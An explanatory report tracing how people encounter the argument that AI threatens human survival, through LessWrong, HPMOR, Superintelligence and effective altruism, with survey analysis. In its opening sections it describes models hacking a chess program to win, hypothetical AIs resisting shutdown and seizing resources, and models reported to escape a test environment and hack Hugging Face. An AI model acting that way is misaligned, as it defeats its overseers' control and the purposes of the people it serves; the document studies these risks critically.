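# How people come to the argument that AI threatens human survival: LessWrong, HPMOR, CFAR, Superintelligence, 80,000 Hours, and who they reach

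## What the argument is and how people come to hear it

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. AI safety is the research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI, mainly from very capable systems. Many of the people who do this work first came across the case for it through the web forum LessWrong, the online novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, the workshops of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, or 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. Most of these draw people in with some other subject.

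### The argument in outline

The argument starts with what AI systems can do. They already outperform people at some tasks, companies are working to extend the list, and there is no obvious reason why human ability should be the limit. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) focuses on systems that would outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems would also make and carry out plans, and have a fairly accurate model of what gaining power would make possible.

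The next step in the argument is that AI systems can learn goals their engineers didn't intend. Engineers train a modern system on data and reward the outputs they like, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* gives some small examples. Models told only to win at chess hacked the program so that it declared checkmate. Another system, trained on a simple video game race that always had a coin along the way, learned to go for the coin and kept doing so when the coin lay off the shortest route.

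Greater intelligence would not by itself correct such an error. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) set out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. One of his examples is a superintelligence that values only calculating the decimals of pi.

On this argument, even a machine built to calculate pi could be dangerous because of instrumental convergence. This is the claim that a few intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so very different agents would have reason to pursue them. A machine that aims to calculate as many digits as possible would have reason to stop people from switching it off or rewriting its goal, because it would then calculate fewer. It would also have reason to acquire more computers, which people may object to giving up. None of this requires malice or a survival instinct.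 Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, had already described self-protection and acquiring resources as tendencies that will appear in advanced systems unless designers counteract them.

Giving an AI a modest goal reduces the danger less than one might expect. Bostrom imagines a system that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again, and it would continue as long as checking didn't interfere with its goal.

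If a system far more capable than people sought power in this way and succeeded, humans would lose control permanently. Carlsmith sets out the argument as six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. In 2021 he put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. Much of the disagreement about the argument arises because the probabilities of the six steps are multiplied together. Among people who think every step is more likely than not, someone who gives each a 60% chance ends up near 5% overall, while someone who gives each 90% ends up above 50%.

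The argument relies heavily on instrumental convergence, which philosophers have challenged. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates claims that defenders often treat as one. Power may well help with many goals, but that does not mean many intelligent agents will pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, as the argument requires. Money would help Thorstad with many goals too, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law also matter. An AI system with slightly wrong goals might show the same restraint. Defenders therefore have to show that training will produce very large errors in an AI system's goals, and Thorstad finds that the usual examples, many of them simple agents in toy games, fall well short of showing this.

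Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give every living human tumours to cure cancer sooner. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This seems weaker evidence than the point about degree, because the orthogonality thesis allows for a clever system that knows what people want. The open question is whether the system acts on that knowledge.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses formal decision theory and reaches an intermediate conclusion. In its model, power is useful for most goals, but in many situations nobody can tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's goals. In those situations the thesis predicts little. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Bostrom similarly cautions that an agent may not find expansion worthwhile if it lacks technology for gathering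 resources easily or competes with others of similar strength. The argument is therefore strongest for systems well beyond present ones, and the behaviour of present systems is only indirect evidence for or against it.

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment without being told to and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently for information that would help with a cybersecurity test. 80,000 Hours cites the case as a warning but still reports no substantial evidence that AI systems develop dangerous power-seeking tendencies unprompted or systematically try to undermine human control.

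### Why it grew up mostly outside universities

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in a 1960 essay that more capable machines would bring the catastrophe of machine dominance closer, according to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. But most of the people who later turned this worry into a continuing programme of work did not hold positions in computer science departments.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer and researcher, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and now describes itself as the first organisation to work on aligning superintelligent AI as a technical problem. (Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.) MIRI wants all AI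 development to stop until somebody has solved that problem.

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute belonged to Oxford University from 2005 until it closed in April 2024, but it was an awkward fit. Sandberg (2024) explains in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history, that academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home in some discipline, and that the institute began with none of these. Its first money came from one enthusiast, the technology author James Martin, through an Oxford school he had endowed. In the early years it had three salaried researchers besides its director, and they sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills. The institute's members began publishing at AI conferences partly to answer AI practitioners who doubted that there was any real science in AI safety.

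David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed AI safety as "very fringe". Computer science departments now have plenty of students who want to study it, but for most of two decades a student was unlikely to hear the argument in a lecture. It circulated in online writing, some of it on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Bostrom's institute started in November 2006 and from which LessWrong grew. People had to come across the argument while reading about something else, so who heard it depended on who read about those other subjects.

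### Two communities

The argument spread mainly through two groups, the rationalist community and effective altruism (EA). The rationalist community gathered around LessWrong and related blogs to study and practise better reasoning. EA is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. It took shape in Oxford around the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, and Ord showed in an early paper that health programmes in poor countries differed in cost-effectiveness by orders of magnitude. EA's route to AI is less direct than LessWrong's and usually goes through longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermism makes extinction look exceptionally bad and work to prevent it look like an exceptionally good use of money.

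The groups share people, ideas and funds. Ord worked at Bostrom's institute. Sandberg describes effective altruists taking up existential risk under the institute's influence, and the institute in turn beginning to choose its topics by asking where its work would make the most difference. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder linked to effective altruism, had given MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025.

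Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, go further and treat the overlapping groups as one community with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. That is reasonable for a study of influence on the technology industry and on policy, but less helpful for working out how people come to the argument. Someone who wants to argue better and someone who wants to give money to the right charity start with different interests, and plenty of people belong to one group without caring for the other.

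### From hearing the argument to working on it

People who talk about "getting into AI safety" can mean any of four things: hearing the argument, finding it plausible, deciding to work on the problem, or finding a place to do so. A source that is effective for one of these may not be for the next. The term "entry point" refers to a source through which a person first hears the argument or first finds it plausible. These are often different sources, encountered years apart.

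People who have heard the argument, even at length, still reach very different conclusions about it. Carlsmith asked a selection of researchers to review his report, and their estimates of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% on average, while forecasters with strong track records put it at 0.38%.

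Most people who find the argument plausible do not change jobs because of it. 80,000 Hours cites a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, and 54% rated alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Yet a 2025 count found only about 1,100 people at organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety. 80,000 Hours thinks the true number working on major AI risks is a few thousand, which is still small. Some of the gap may be sensible, since most respondents in the same survey also thought alignment harder than other problems in AI, and a person may accept the argument but conclude that somebody else is better placed to act on it.

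Applications to MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and by late 2025, Transformer reported, admission was nearly as competitive as Harvard's. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than a stranger from the internet. A forum or workshop that introduces people to each other therefore helps its members find work in the field as well as learn about the argument. Its alumni could be common among working researchers even if it persuaded no more people than a book did.

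The order can also vary, and someone may join a group before hearing the argument. Ahmed and colleagues open with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group to find like-minded people, reads *Superintelligence* there, and only later picks a career.

### What surveys of these routes get wrong

Most of the numbers on how people come to the argument are from surveys of those who came to it and stayed, so they are subject to survivorship bias. Rose, who surveyed 217 people for Open Philanthropy in late 2020, acknowledges that the survey is "primarily data about success stories" and captures very little about people who started towards this work and then turned away. It may include people whom a source partly put off, but not those whom it put off completely.

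Suppose a blog and a lecture series each reach 1,000 people and each bring 50 of them into AI safety. The blog also puts 50 others off the subject, while the lectures put off 400. If one in ten of those put off would otherwise have come in later by another route, the blog's net gain is 45 people (50 minus 5) and the lectures' is 10 (50 minus 40). A survey of people in the field would count 50 from each, so the two would look equally effective, because the survey leaves out everyone who was put off.

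Referral bias comes from who fills in the form. It is the overcounting of a source that sent its own audience to the survey. Suppose the field has 1,000 people, and 200 of them came through a particular podcast. If one in ten of everybody responds, the podcast accounts for 20 of 100 answers, which matches its true share. If the host urges listeners to take part and three in ten of them do, it accounts for 60 of 140, or 43%. Asking respondents where they found the link allows a partial correction. Rose invited people instead of using an open link, but the invitations went mostly to those whom Open Philanthropy or its advisers already knew and rated highly. A route will therefore probably look better if the people who took it move in the funder's circles.

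The remaining difficulty is that the survey questions are usually about something other than AI risk. Rose asked when people first came across effective altruism and neighbouring ideas, and the average answer was age 20. That is weak evidence of when they heard the case for AI existential risk. A person might read about malaria nets at 18, call that their introduction to effective altruism, and not think about AI until 24. Such surveys also count people who never take an interest in AI.

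Surveys of effective altruists increasingly miss people who work on AI safety. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a Substack essay republished on the EA Forum, describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now identify solely as people working on AI safety. This is one writer's impression, not a count, but if it is roughly right, these surveys will reach a shrinking share of the field. They are also unlikely to include someone who first heard the argument in a video and never took an interest in effective altruism.

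## LessWrong: a forum about reasoning

LessWrong is a public web forum where people post long essays and argue about them in the comments. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and a writer's votes add up to a score called karma. Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, runs the site. The forum's founding essays are mostly about bias and probability, and they still shape how people there discuss AI.

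### From one writer's essays to a forum

In 2001 Yudkowsky set up SL4, a mailing list for discussing superintelligence. *Rationalists* (Kleske, 2026), a sharply critical primer, begins its history of the rationalist movement with SL4. The list could attract only people already interested in the subject.

Yudkowsky reached far more readers by writing about reasoning than by writing about AI. From late 2006 he posted on the blog Overcoming Bias, almost daily for long stretches, about why people reason badly and how they might do better. Many of the essays build on earlier ones, and readers came to call the collection the Sequences. In early 2009 he moved to LessWrong, a new site where anybody could post.

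In a March 2009 post, Yudkowsky wrote that many causes gain when people reason better, because it takes a little more rationality than usual to see the case for them. He described his own institute as an extreme example, and said that after years of getting bogged down he had turned to creating rationalists. Yet he wanted the new forum to establish itself first as a place about reasoning, so its rules included a request not to mention the singularity or artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) until the end of April. When the essays came out as a book in 2015, he wrote in the preface that it had been a mistake to aim them at big, difficult problems rather than readers' everyday lives.

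The forum shrank in the middle of the 2010s, after Yudkowsky and other popular writers had taken their work elsewhere. The decline shows in the comments on the community census, a voluntary survey that users have run in most years since 2009. People who fill it in customarily leave a comment to say so, and others give them karma for it. LessWrong's *Surveys* lists 728 comments on the 2014 call for responses, 273 on the 2016 call and 75 on the 2017 call. The 2016 organisers called theirs a "diaspora" survey because so much of the community had moved to other blogs and sites. It drew 3,083 responses, the most of any year, but *2022 Survey Results* puts the 2017 total at about 300.

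A small team led by Oliver Habryka rebuilt the site in 2017, with new software and closer moderation. In 2018 they added the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical research. Only approved members can post there directly, but their posts also appear on LessWrong, where someone who came for an essay on bias will see them.

The Alignment Forum also made the subject easier to learn. In 2017 the field still depended on conversations with a few researchers, mostly around MIRI and the researcher Paul Christiano. Habryka's team estimated that learning enough from public material to contribute then took more than 200 hours, if it was possible at all. By 2020 their estimate was 20 to 30 hours. That year Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, said the forum had raised the quality of the field's teaching materials from 0.1 to 3 out of 10.

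### How essays on reasoning lead to AI

Very few of the steps that lead readers of the Sequences towards AI risk are about AI. One early essay is about scope insensitivity, the tendency to feel much the same about a harm regardless of how many it affects. In a study Yudkowsky describes there, people said they would pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The essay's lesson is to multiply by the number affected rather than trust the feeling. A reader who accepts this has a reason to treat the death of everybody as far worse than the death of a million people, even though the two may feel much alike.

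Other essays teach readers to hold beliefs with different degrees of confidence. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) includes a standard exercise in this, about a cancer test that comes back positive for 8% of people without cancer. Suppose 1% of those tested have cancer and the test detects 90% of cases. Out of 10,000 people, 90 of the 100 with cancer will test positive, and so will 792 of the 9,900 without it. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 10% chance of having cancer (90 out of 882). In the forum's vocabulary, the original 1% is a "prior", and revising it to 10% after a positive test is an "update".

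People on LessWrong also talk about AI in terms of probabilities. Someone who sorts claims into proven and unproven can set aside the case for AI existential risk as unproven, but someone used to working with a 10% chance of cancer will find a 10% chance of extinction harder to ignore. The cancer figure comes from counting patients, while there are no past AI catastrophes to count, so expressing both risks as percentages makes the estimates look more alike than they are.

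Another group of essays, from late 2007, covers evolution. Yudkowsky describes natural selection as a mindless optimisation process that favours whatever leaves more descendants. Yet it produced people who enjoy sweet food more than is good for them and who use contraception, so a process can select hard for one thing and produce minds that want others. When a later post argues that training can likewise give an AI system goals its engineers did not intend, the reader already knows the example and the terms. The comparison between evolution and AI training is open to dispute, but someone who absorbed it from an essay about biology may not notice how much of the argument depends on it.

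The forum's interest in consistent preferences also leads towards the argument that AI threatens human survival. In 2024 and 2025 the census organiser tested respondents' consistency by asking how much of one good they would trade for another, with the questions arranged in a loop. The 2024 respondents did rather badly. For example, someone might be willing to pay $60,000 for a sports car, swap the car for 20 weeks of holiday, and sell each week for $2,000. After making those trades, they would have turned $60,000 into $40,000 and have no car. Philosophers call a set of trades that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. According to related results in decision theory, an agent that avoids such losses and meets some further conditions acts as if it were maximising a single quantity. Writers on the forum have used this to predict that very capable AI systems will pursue goals single-mindedly.

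Kleske describes the movement as treating human reason as "broken firmware in need of patching", and mocks its mixture of probability theory and "apocalyptic prophecy". The serious objection behind the mockery is that a reader who has spent months learning to distrust intuition may discount their own feeling that the argument about AI is too strange to be true. That feeling is sometimes only prejudice against an unfamiliar idea, but it can also be a useful sign that one of a long series of plausible steps is wrong. The essays don't give readers a reliable way to tell which.

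It is uncertain how many people follow this whole path. In the 2023 census, 38% of respondents had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, and 9% had never looked at them. Many newer visitors probably read the AI posts first and the essays on reasoning later, if at all, because AI chatbots now recommend LessWrong as a place to discuss AI and send it hundreds or thousands of people a day.

### From reading to meetups and jobs

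Many regular users also know each other in person. About 40% of the 2023 respondents had been to a LessWrong meetup, and 14% went regularly. Roughly one in six had been in a relationship with someone they met through the community. Lightcone owns Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley. More than 600 people attended its annual gathering there for bloggers and their readers in 2025. That November, 41 writers paid to stay at Lighthaven and publish something every day, and they produced almost 30% of the forum's posts that month.

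Someone who wants to work on AI safety but has no relevant degree can post an analysis on LessWrong, get criticism from working researchers within days, and build a public record that employers can read. Meetups let other people get to know that person, which matters because employers in the field find it easier to hire acquaintances than strangers. Rose's 2020 survey for Open Philanthropy mostly covered people the funder already rated highly, and he ran another in 2023 with about 350 respondents. From the two surveys, he concluded that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had greatly affected careers in AI safety, though he doubted that such surveys capture the harm a site does.

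The most ambitious claims about the forum's influence concern the AI companies. Kleske traces OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind back to the rationalist movement. The forum's operators at Lightcone similarly believe that its ideas have heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI developers. The critic and the operators agree, but both have a reason to make the influence look large. Kleske is warning readers about the movement, and Lightcone depends on donations. The forum may also have influenced these leaders without persuading them to be careful, since a person can take from it mainly the belief that very powerful AI is possible and worth building.

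Most LessWrong readers never take an active part in the forum or its meetups. Even among people committed enough to fill in a long census in 2023, 42% had never posted or commented and 60% had never attended a meetup.

### Who reads it

LessWrong had about 4.2 million unique users and 22 million page views in 2025. The number of people was smaller, because web analytics tend to count someone who reads on a phone and a laptop as two users. It had almost twice as many users as in 2024, but page views and visits grew by only about 65%, so the average user viewed fewer pages. That average was about five, so most users cannot have been reading through hundreds of essays.

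The census covers a much smaller and more devoted group. *The LessWrong Community Census* credits its start to Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who was one of the forum's best-known early writers. The current organiser works on rationalist meetups, not for the site. The 2025 round stayed open into January 2026 and also invited responses from people who consider themselves only "rationalist adjacent". The profile here comes from the 2024 round, which 279 people answered, about one for every 15,000 users the site had the following year. Half of them had taken an earlier census, and in 2022, 172 of the 186 responses came in the first week. Both facts suggest that the people who answer are frequent visitors.

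In 2024 their median age was 31, and half were between 25 and 37. About 81% were cisgender men, 7% cisgender women, 5% transgender women and 4% non-binary. Nearly half lived in the United States, and the United Kingdom, Canada and Germany each had 6% or 7%. White non-Hispanic people made up 78%. Politically, 36% chose "liberal" as the closest label, 28% "libertarian" and 5% "conservative".

Of the respondents, 37% worked or studied in practical computing, 15% in AI and 6% in other academic computer science. Law and medicine had 3% each, and philosophy and physics less than 2%. Only 9% had a PhD, though 19% were still students. So the forum reaches programmers in their twenties and thirties well, but few of the lawyers and officials whom AI policy also needs.

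Respondents found the site in the following ways. The last column covers only those who had joined the community within the past year.

| How respondents found LessWrong | 2023 (523 answers) | 2024 (260 answers) | 2024, newcomers (42 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* | 28% | 22% | 19% |
| Slate Star Codex or Astral Codex Ten | 16% | 17% | 21% |
| A friend | 11% | 13% | 5% |
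| Another blog | 10% | 10% | 17% |
| A search engine | 7% | 8% | 7% |
| There since Overcoming Bias | 8% | 8% | – |
| An effective altruism site | 4% | 5% | 7% |

Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel was still the largest single source in 2024, almost ten years after he finished it. Among newcomers, Alexander's blogs came first by nine people to eight, a difference too small to be meaningful. More importantly, most respondents came from other writing by the same few people and their friends. Only a small share came from effective altruism sites, and in 2023 just 28% counted themselves as effective altruists without reservation. These numbers include few of the visitors whom chatbots now send, who may have quite different backgrounds.

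### Astral Codex Ten and its wider readership

Alexander started the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013 and has continued it since 2021 as Astral Codex Ten. Like Yudkowsky's essays, it attracts readers with subjects other than AI, but it covers more of them and its tone is lighter. *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) highlights findings on long COVID, architecture, cryptocurrency, the punishment of shoplifters and what happened to readers who took the drug ayahuasca, but none on AI.

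Posts on AI appear among all this and reach people who would never have looked for them. Sometimes an essay starts on another subject and then turns to AI. Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", one of his most popular, is about competition that leaves everybody worse off, as when fishermen empty a lake because each expects the others to do so. He brings in superintelligence only towards the end, as something that could make such a trap permanent or end it. In 2025 he helped write the AI 2027 scenario, whose website Lightcone designed.

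Astral Codex Ten's survey had 5,975 respondents in 2025, more than twenty times as many as LessWrong's latest. Part of the difference is that the blog emails every subscriber about its survey, while LessWrong users have to notice a post in December. The audiences also overlap, since nearly half of those who took the 2022 LessWrong census had taken the blog's survey that year.

The wider readership is not very different. The census organiser compared Astral Codex Ten's readers with the American public in *the general social survey and the acx survey* and found them younger, with more students and fewer retired people. The organiser's impression was that 80 to 90 percent of the people at in-person meetups were men. The comparison doesn't show how many readers Alexander has persuaded about AI. Readers appeared less worried about AI than the public, but the national survey had asked about AI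 taking people's jobs, while the blog's survey had asked about existential risk.

The evidence that the blog can change what people do is slightly better. It published voting guides for some American cities, and about half of its readers who voted there, some 500 people, said that a guide had changed their vote. However, a career is harder to change than a vote on a local question.

### What puts academics off

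Krueger's remark that academics long dismissed AI safety as "very fringe" was about the field in general, but much of its work appeared on LessWrong. University researchers get credit for peer-reviewed papers that colleagues can cite, so a young academic gets no credit for replying to a forum post. The post has comments and a karma score instead of peer review, and its writer may use a pseudonym and may not have read the academic work on the same question.

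Serious research on the forum appears beside material that may put outsiders off. The page that lists the forum's surveys includes a study of 2,778 AI authors, which a computer scientist might want to read. The same page also lists "Do Women Like Assholes?", "Polyamory is Rational(ist)" and several posts on cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. The forum's census includes a question about IQ, which an outsider could easily take for vanity. Only 66 people gave a score in 2024, and the average was 137, though people with high scores are presumably keener to report them.

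The vocabulary is a further obstacle. In the 2025 call for responses, the organiser hopes to raise "the sanity waterline", meaning the general standard of reasoning in society, and offers one comment as a "Schelling point" for replies. In game theory, a Schelling point is a choice people settle on without arranging it, because each expects the others to pick it. Such terms save regulars time, but newcomers have to learn them before they can tell whether a post contains a new idea or an old one under another name. After finding a few old ideas under new names, a specialist will probably stop reading.

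Defenders of the forum point out that its users took an early interest in deep learning, the failure of many psychology findings to replicate, cryptocurrency, the COVID pandemic and AI risk. This counts in their favour, since it is hard to call people cranks for worrying early about something that governments now discuss. But people who like the site chose these examples, and all of them are successes. To judge the users as forecasters, one would also need to know what they got excited about that came to nothing.

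A stronger defence is that for years there was nowhere else to do this work. Few academic journals or conferences would have taken an informal argument about machines that did not yet exist, and researchers outside universities needed somewhere to criticise each other's drafts. This is a better reason for having the forum than for leaving the results there. Some contributors have urged colleagues to rewrite their best posts as papers, which takes weeks but puts them where academics will look.

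Defenders can also say that critics judge the site by its loudest users. The comments under Alexander's posts on crime seem full of people demanding harsher sentences, yet 86% of respondents to his 2025 survey wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter. LessWrong's readers may likewise be more ordinary than its comments suggest. But a professor deciding whether to be associated with the site sees only the comments, as do the professor's colleagues.

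Tidying up the forum for academics would have its own drawback, because the odd mixture of subjects is much of what attracts everyone else. In late 2025 one regular complained that the front page felt "corporate", and was delighted when the writers staying at Lighthaven filled it with a wider range of topics. Some academics come to accept the forum as it is. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who had known many of its writers for years, decided he was a rationalist after attending the 2025 gathering in Berkeley.

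## Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality: a novel published online

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, or HPMOR, is a fan fiction novel, meaning that it uses another author's characters and setting. Yudkowsky published it free on FanFiction.Net between February 2010 and March 2015. It has 122 chapters and more than 660,000 words, which makes it longer than most translations of *War and Peace*. Yudkowsky wrote it to promote the rationalist community and the skills he had been teaching on LessWrong, but the plot is not about AI.

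### The story and its lessons

In J. K. Rowling's original, Harry Potter is an orphan raised by an aunt and uncle who hate magic. In Yudkowsky's version, his aunt has married an Oxford professor, and they have taught Harry science at home. At eleven he learns that magic is real and goes to Hogwarts, a boarding school for wizards, where he runs experiments on spells with his classmates Hermione Granger and Draco Malfoy. The story covers one school year and ends with Harry defeating the dark wizard Voldemort.

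Many chapters are named after ideas in psychology or the philosophy of science, such as "The Planning Fallacy", "Belief in Belief" and "Noticing Confusion". The planning fallacy is the habit of planning as if nothing will go wrong. Harry explains it to a teacher while insisting he needs to buy a first-aid kit.

Chapter 8, "Positive Bias", shows the method well. On the train to school, Harry sets Hermione a puzzle. He has written down a rule for sets of three numbers and tells her that 2-4-6 fits it. She can propose other sets, and he will say whether each one fits. She tries sets like 4-6-8 and 10-12-14, gets a yes every time, and answers that the numbers go up by two. Harry hints that this is wrong. She tries sets like 10-20-30, gets a yes each time again, and decides that the numbers go up in equal steps. The actual rule is only that each number is larger than the one before.

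Hermione proposed only sets that she expected to fit, so Harry kept saying yes. If she had tried 1-2-50, expecting a no, she would have learned from his yes that her theory was wrong. The psychologist Peter Wason devised this puzzle in 1960, and most of his subjects made the same mistake. Yudkowsky had already described the puzzle in a 2007 essay, but a reader of the novel can make the mistake alongside Hermione and is probably more likely to remember it.

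Yudkowsky also built the plot so that readers could work out its secrets in advance. Near the end, with Harry surrounded by armed enemies, Yudkowsky gave readers 60 hours to post a way for Harry to escape, and they found one. If they had failed, the story would have had a shorter and sadder ending.

### From a school of magic to AI

The novel's most direct route to AI was the notes that Yudkowsky posted alongside the chapters. In *Author's Note 119*, posted four days before the last chapter, Yudkowsky (2015) told readers that MIRI was looking for a new executive and for "competent mathematicians" interested in making advanced AI systems pursue the right values, a problem he called his "real work". The novel's website also has a page about CFAR in its main menu. The novel still helps him find an audience. The introduction to *HPMOR* (Duleba and Yudkowsky, 2025), an interview about the novel's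 characters and plot, urges fans to order his forthcoming non-fiction book about the danger from AI.

The story prepares readers for the argument in several ways. Harry refuses to accept death as a natural part of life and thinks people should defeat it. In this version, Dementors, the creatures that guard the wizards' prison, are shadows of death, and Harry learns to destroy them. At the end of the book, he plans to use the Philosopher's Stone to restore everyone's health and youth. A reader who comes to share his view that every death is a disaster will easily see human extinction as the worst disaster.

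Harry is also a danger to the world. Prophecies foretell this, so Voldemort makes him swear a magically binding vow never to risk destroying it. Alignment researchers worry about a similar problem, how to restrain someone clever and powerful who means well, though the novel doesn't draw the comparison. The inscription on a magic mirror is a more deliberate reference to AI. In Rowling's book, the inscription read backwards promises to show "your heart's desire". Yudkowsky changed this to "your coherent extrapolated volition", his 2004 term for what a superintelligent AI should aim at, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

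Another theme of the novel is what Harry calls heroic responsibility. He tells Hermione that reporting a problem to a teacher doesn't end her duty to solve it, because she is still responsible for the result if the teacher fails. A reader who takes this seriously can't easily assume that governments or professors will deal with a threat to humanity, which may explain why some readers change careers. The idea also demands a lot of teenagers, and it may encourage some of them to overrate their own importance.

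The opening chapters teach readers to take strange claims seriously. When a letter arrives saying that Harry is a wizard, his father calls it nonsense. Harry also thinks magic very unlikely, but he points out that the claim is easy to test and gets his parents to agree beforehand on what would settle the question. A witch then visits, lifts his father into the air and turns herself into a cat, and Harry immediately changes his mind. The scene is good practice for readers who dismiss ideas because they sound silly. But a novelist decides which strange claims turn out to be true. Harry's own theories about magic often fail, yet the biggest claim he meets is correct and his sceptical father is wrong. There is no similarly decisive test of the argument that AI threatens human survival.

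James Miller, an economist who knew Yudkowsky and had donated to his institute, called the novel an "excellent marketing strategy" in a 2012 book. He thought its lessons could help readers get past their doubts about a prediction that sounds like pseudoscience. He also called the strategy "profoundly arrogant", because it assumes that people who become more rational will agree with Yudkowsky, though Miller himself did agree with him. A simpler explanation for why readers come to agree is that anyone who finishes 660,000 words by one author has spent dozens of hours enjoying his writing and will probably be receptive to his other opinions, whether or not they now reason any better.

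### How many people have read it

Nobody has a reliable count of readers. Habryka, who runs LessWrong and was a manager of a grant-making fund, wrote in 2019 that hundreds of thousands of people, if not more, had read the novel, and that it had more reviews than any other Harry Potter story on FanFiction.Net. The review count shows that the novel had an unusually devoted following, but it is a poor guide to the number of readers, because the site lets people review every chapter separately and readers posted their solutions to Harry's final predicament as reviews.

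The book has been translated into at least 14 languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Hebrew and Japanese. Fans recorded an audiobook, which was twice a finalist for a podcasting award. The original text, the translations and the audiobook are all free. Yudkowsky turned down a suggestion to remove Rowling's characters and sell the book as an original story, because many scenes make sense only to readers who know her books. Rowling and her agents refused permission to a Russian publisher that wanted to sell a translation. Enthusiasts who want to distribute printed copies therefore have to give them away or share the costs.

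The largest such effort was in Russia. In July 2018 Mikhail Samin, a former head of the country's Pastafarian Church, a parody religion, asked the public for about $17,000 to print 1,000 copies of the Russian translation in three volumes. He raised that sum within 30 hours. By the end of September, 7,278 people had contributed about $175,000, and he printed 21,000 copies. About 11,000 went to contributors, which left thousands to give away.

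### Books for olympiad contestants

In early 2019 another Russian enthusiast, Mikhail Yagudin, applied for $28,000 to give the novel to contestants at two competitions for school students, the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in St Petersburg. He expected to reach about 650 students and to spend no more than $43 on each set of four hardbacks. The books were for all contestants, although the application's title mentioned only "winners".

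He applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports projects meant to improve the long-run future. *April 2019* (2019), the fund's announcement of that round of grants, lists his request among those its managers recommended. The Centre for Effective Altruism had to approve their choices, but before it decided, a private donor paid instead.

In his case for the grant, Habryka wrote that a substantial number of the best people in his community had come to it through the novel, including some of that round's grantees and some of the people choosing them. He argued that Olympiad contestants were exceptionally able, and young enough not to have settled on a university or career. He thought the project's organisers were the weakest part of the case, because he didn't know Yagudin, but he was reassured because he believed Yagudin's team was coordinating with the people behind the Russian printing.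 Samin, who led that printing, later said that this was false and that he had been surprised to learn of the grant.

The announcement drew well over a hundred comments, many critical of this grant. One commenter said that the grant felt right to the fund's managers but lacked the evidence and careful analysis that effective altruists claim to demand. The commenter argued that cheaper books or the philosopher Peter Singer's free TED talk could interest students in effective altruism, and that mathematics olympiad students probably didn't need to be taught reasoning. Terzic, another commenter, thought that material directly about AI would do more for less money than 2,000 pages of fan fiction, and warned of damage to the fund's reputation. Others expected some students to dislike the novel and think less of the people who had sent it.

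Yagudin replied that he couldn't have given out the other books. The olympiad organisers he approached had read HPMOR, which did a lot to make any gift possible. Habryka added that the novel teaches skills that olympiad winners lack. He was confident of this partly because he had taken part in summer-camp events that tried to teach them those skills. He also said it would be wrong to try to persuade schoolchildren to join a movement, and that the purpose was to help them think better and consider the long-run future for themselves.

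That last answer is hard to reconcile with the rest of the case. Habryka's first piece of evidence was that the novel had brought people into his community. In his application, Yagudin described the books as a way for effective altruists or rationalists to make "initial contact" with gifted students, and proposed adding a leaflet about both movements. He also said that he had not approached the olympiads as an effective altruist because of the risk to the movement's reputation. The organisers knew what was in the novel, but a parent might reasonably have wanted to know why somebody was paying for it.

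The cost was easier to defend. In the same round, the fund gave several individuals $30,000 each to do research or prepare for it. By that standard, the books would have been worth buying if they led one contestant in 650 to do useful work they would not otherwise have done. An effect that small is very hard to detect. If five of every 650 contestants already went into AI safety, the books would have raised the number to six, but the number could easily vary by more than one from year to year anyway.

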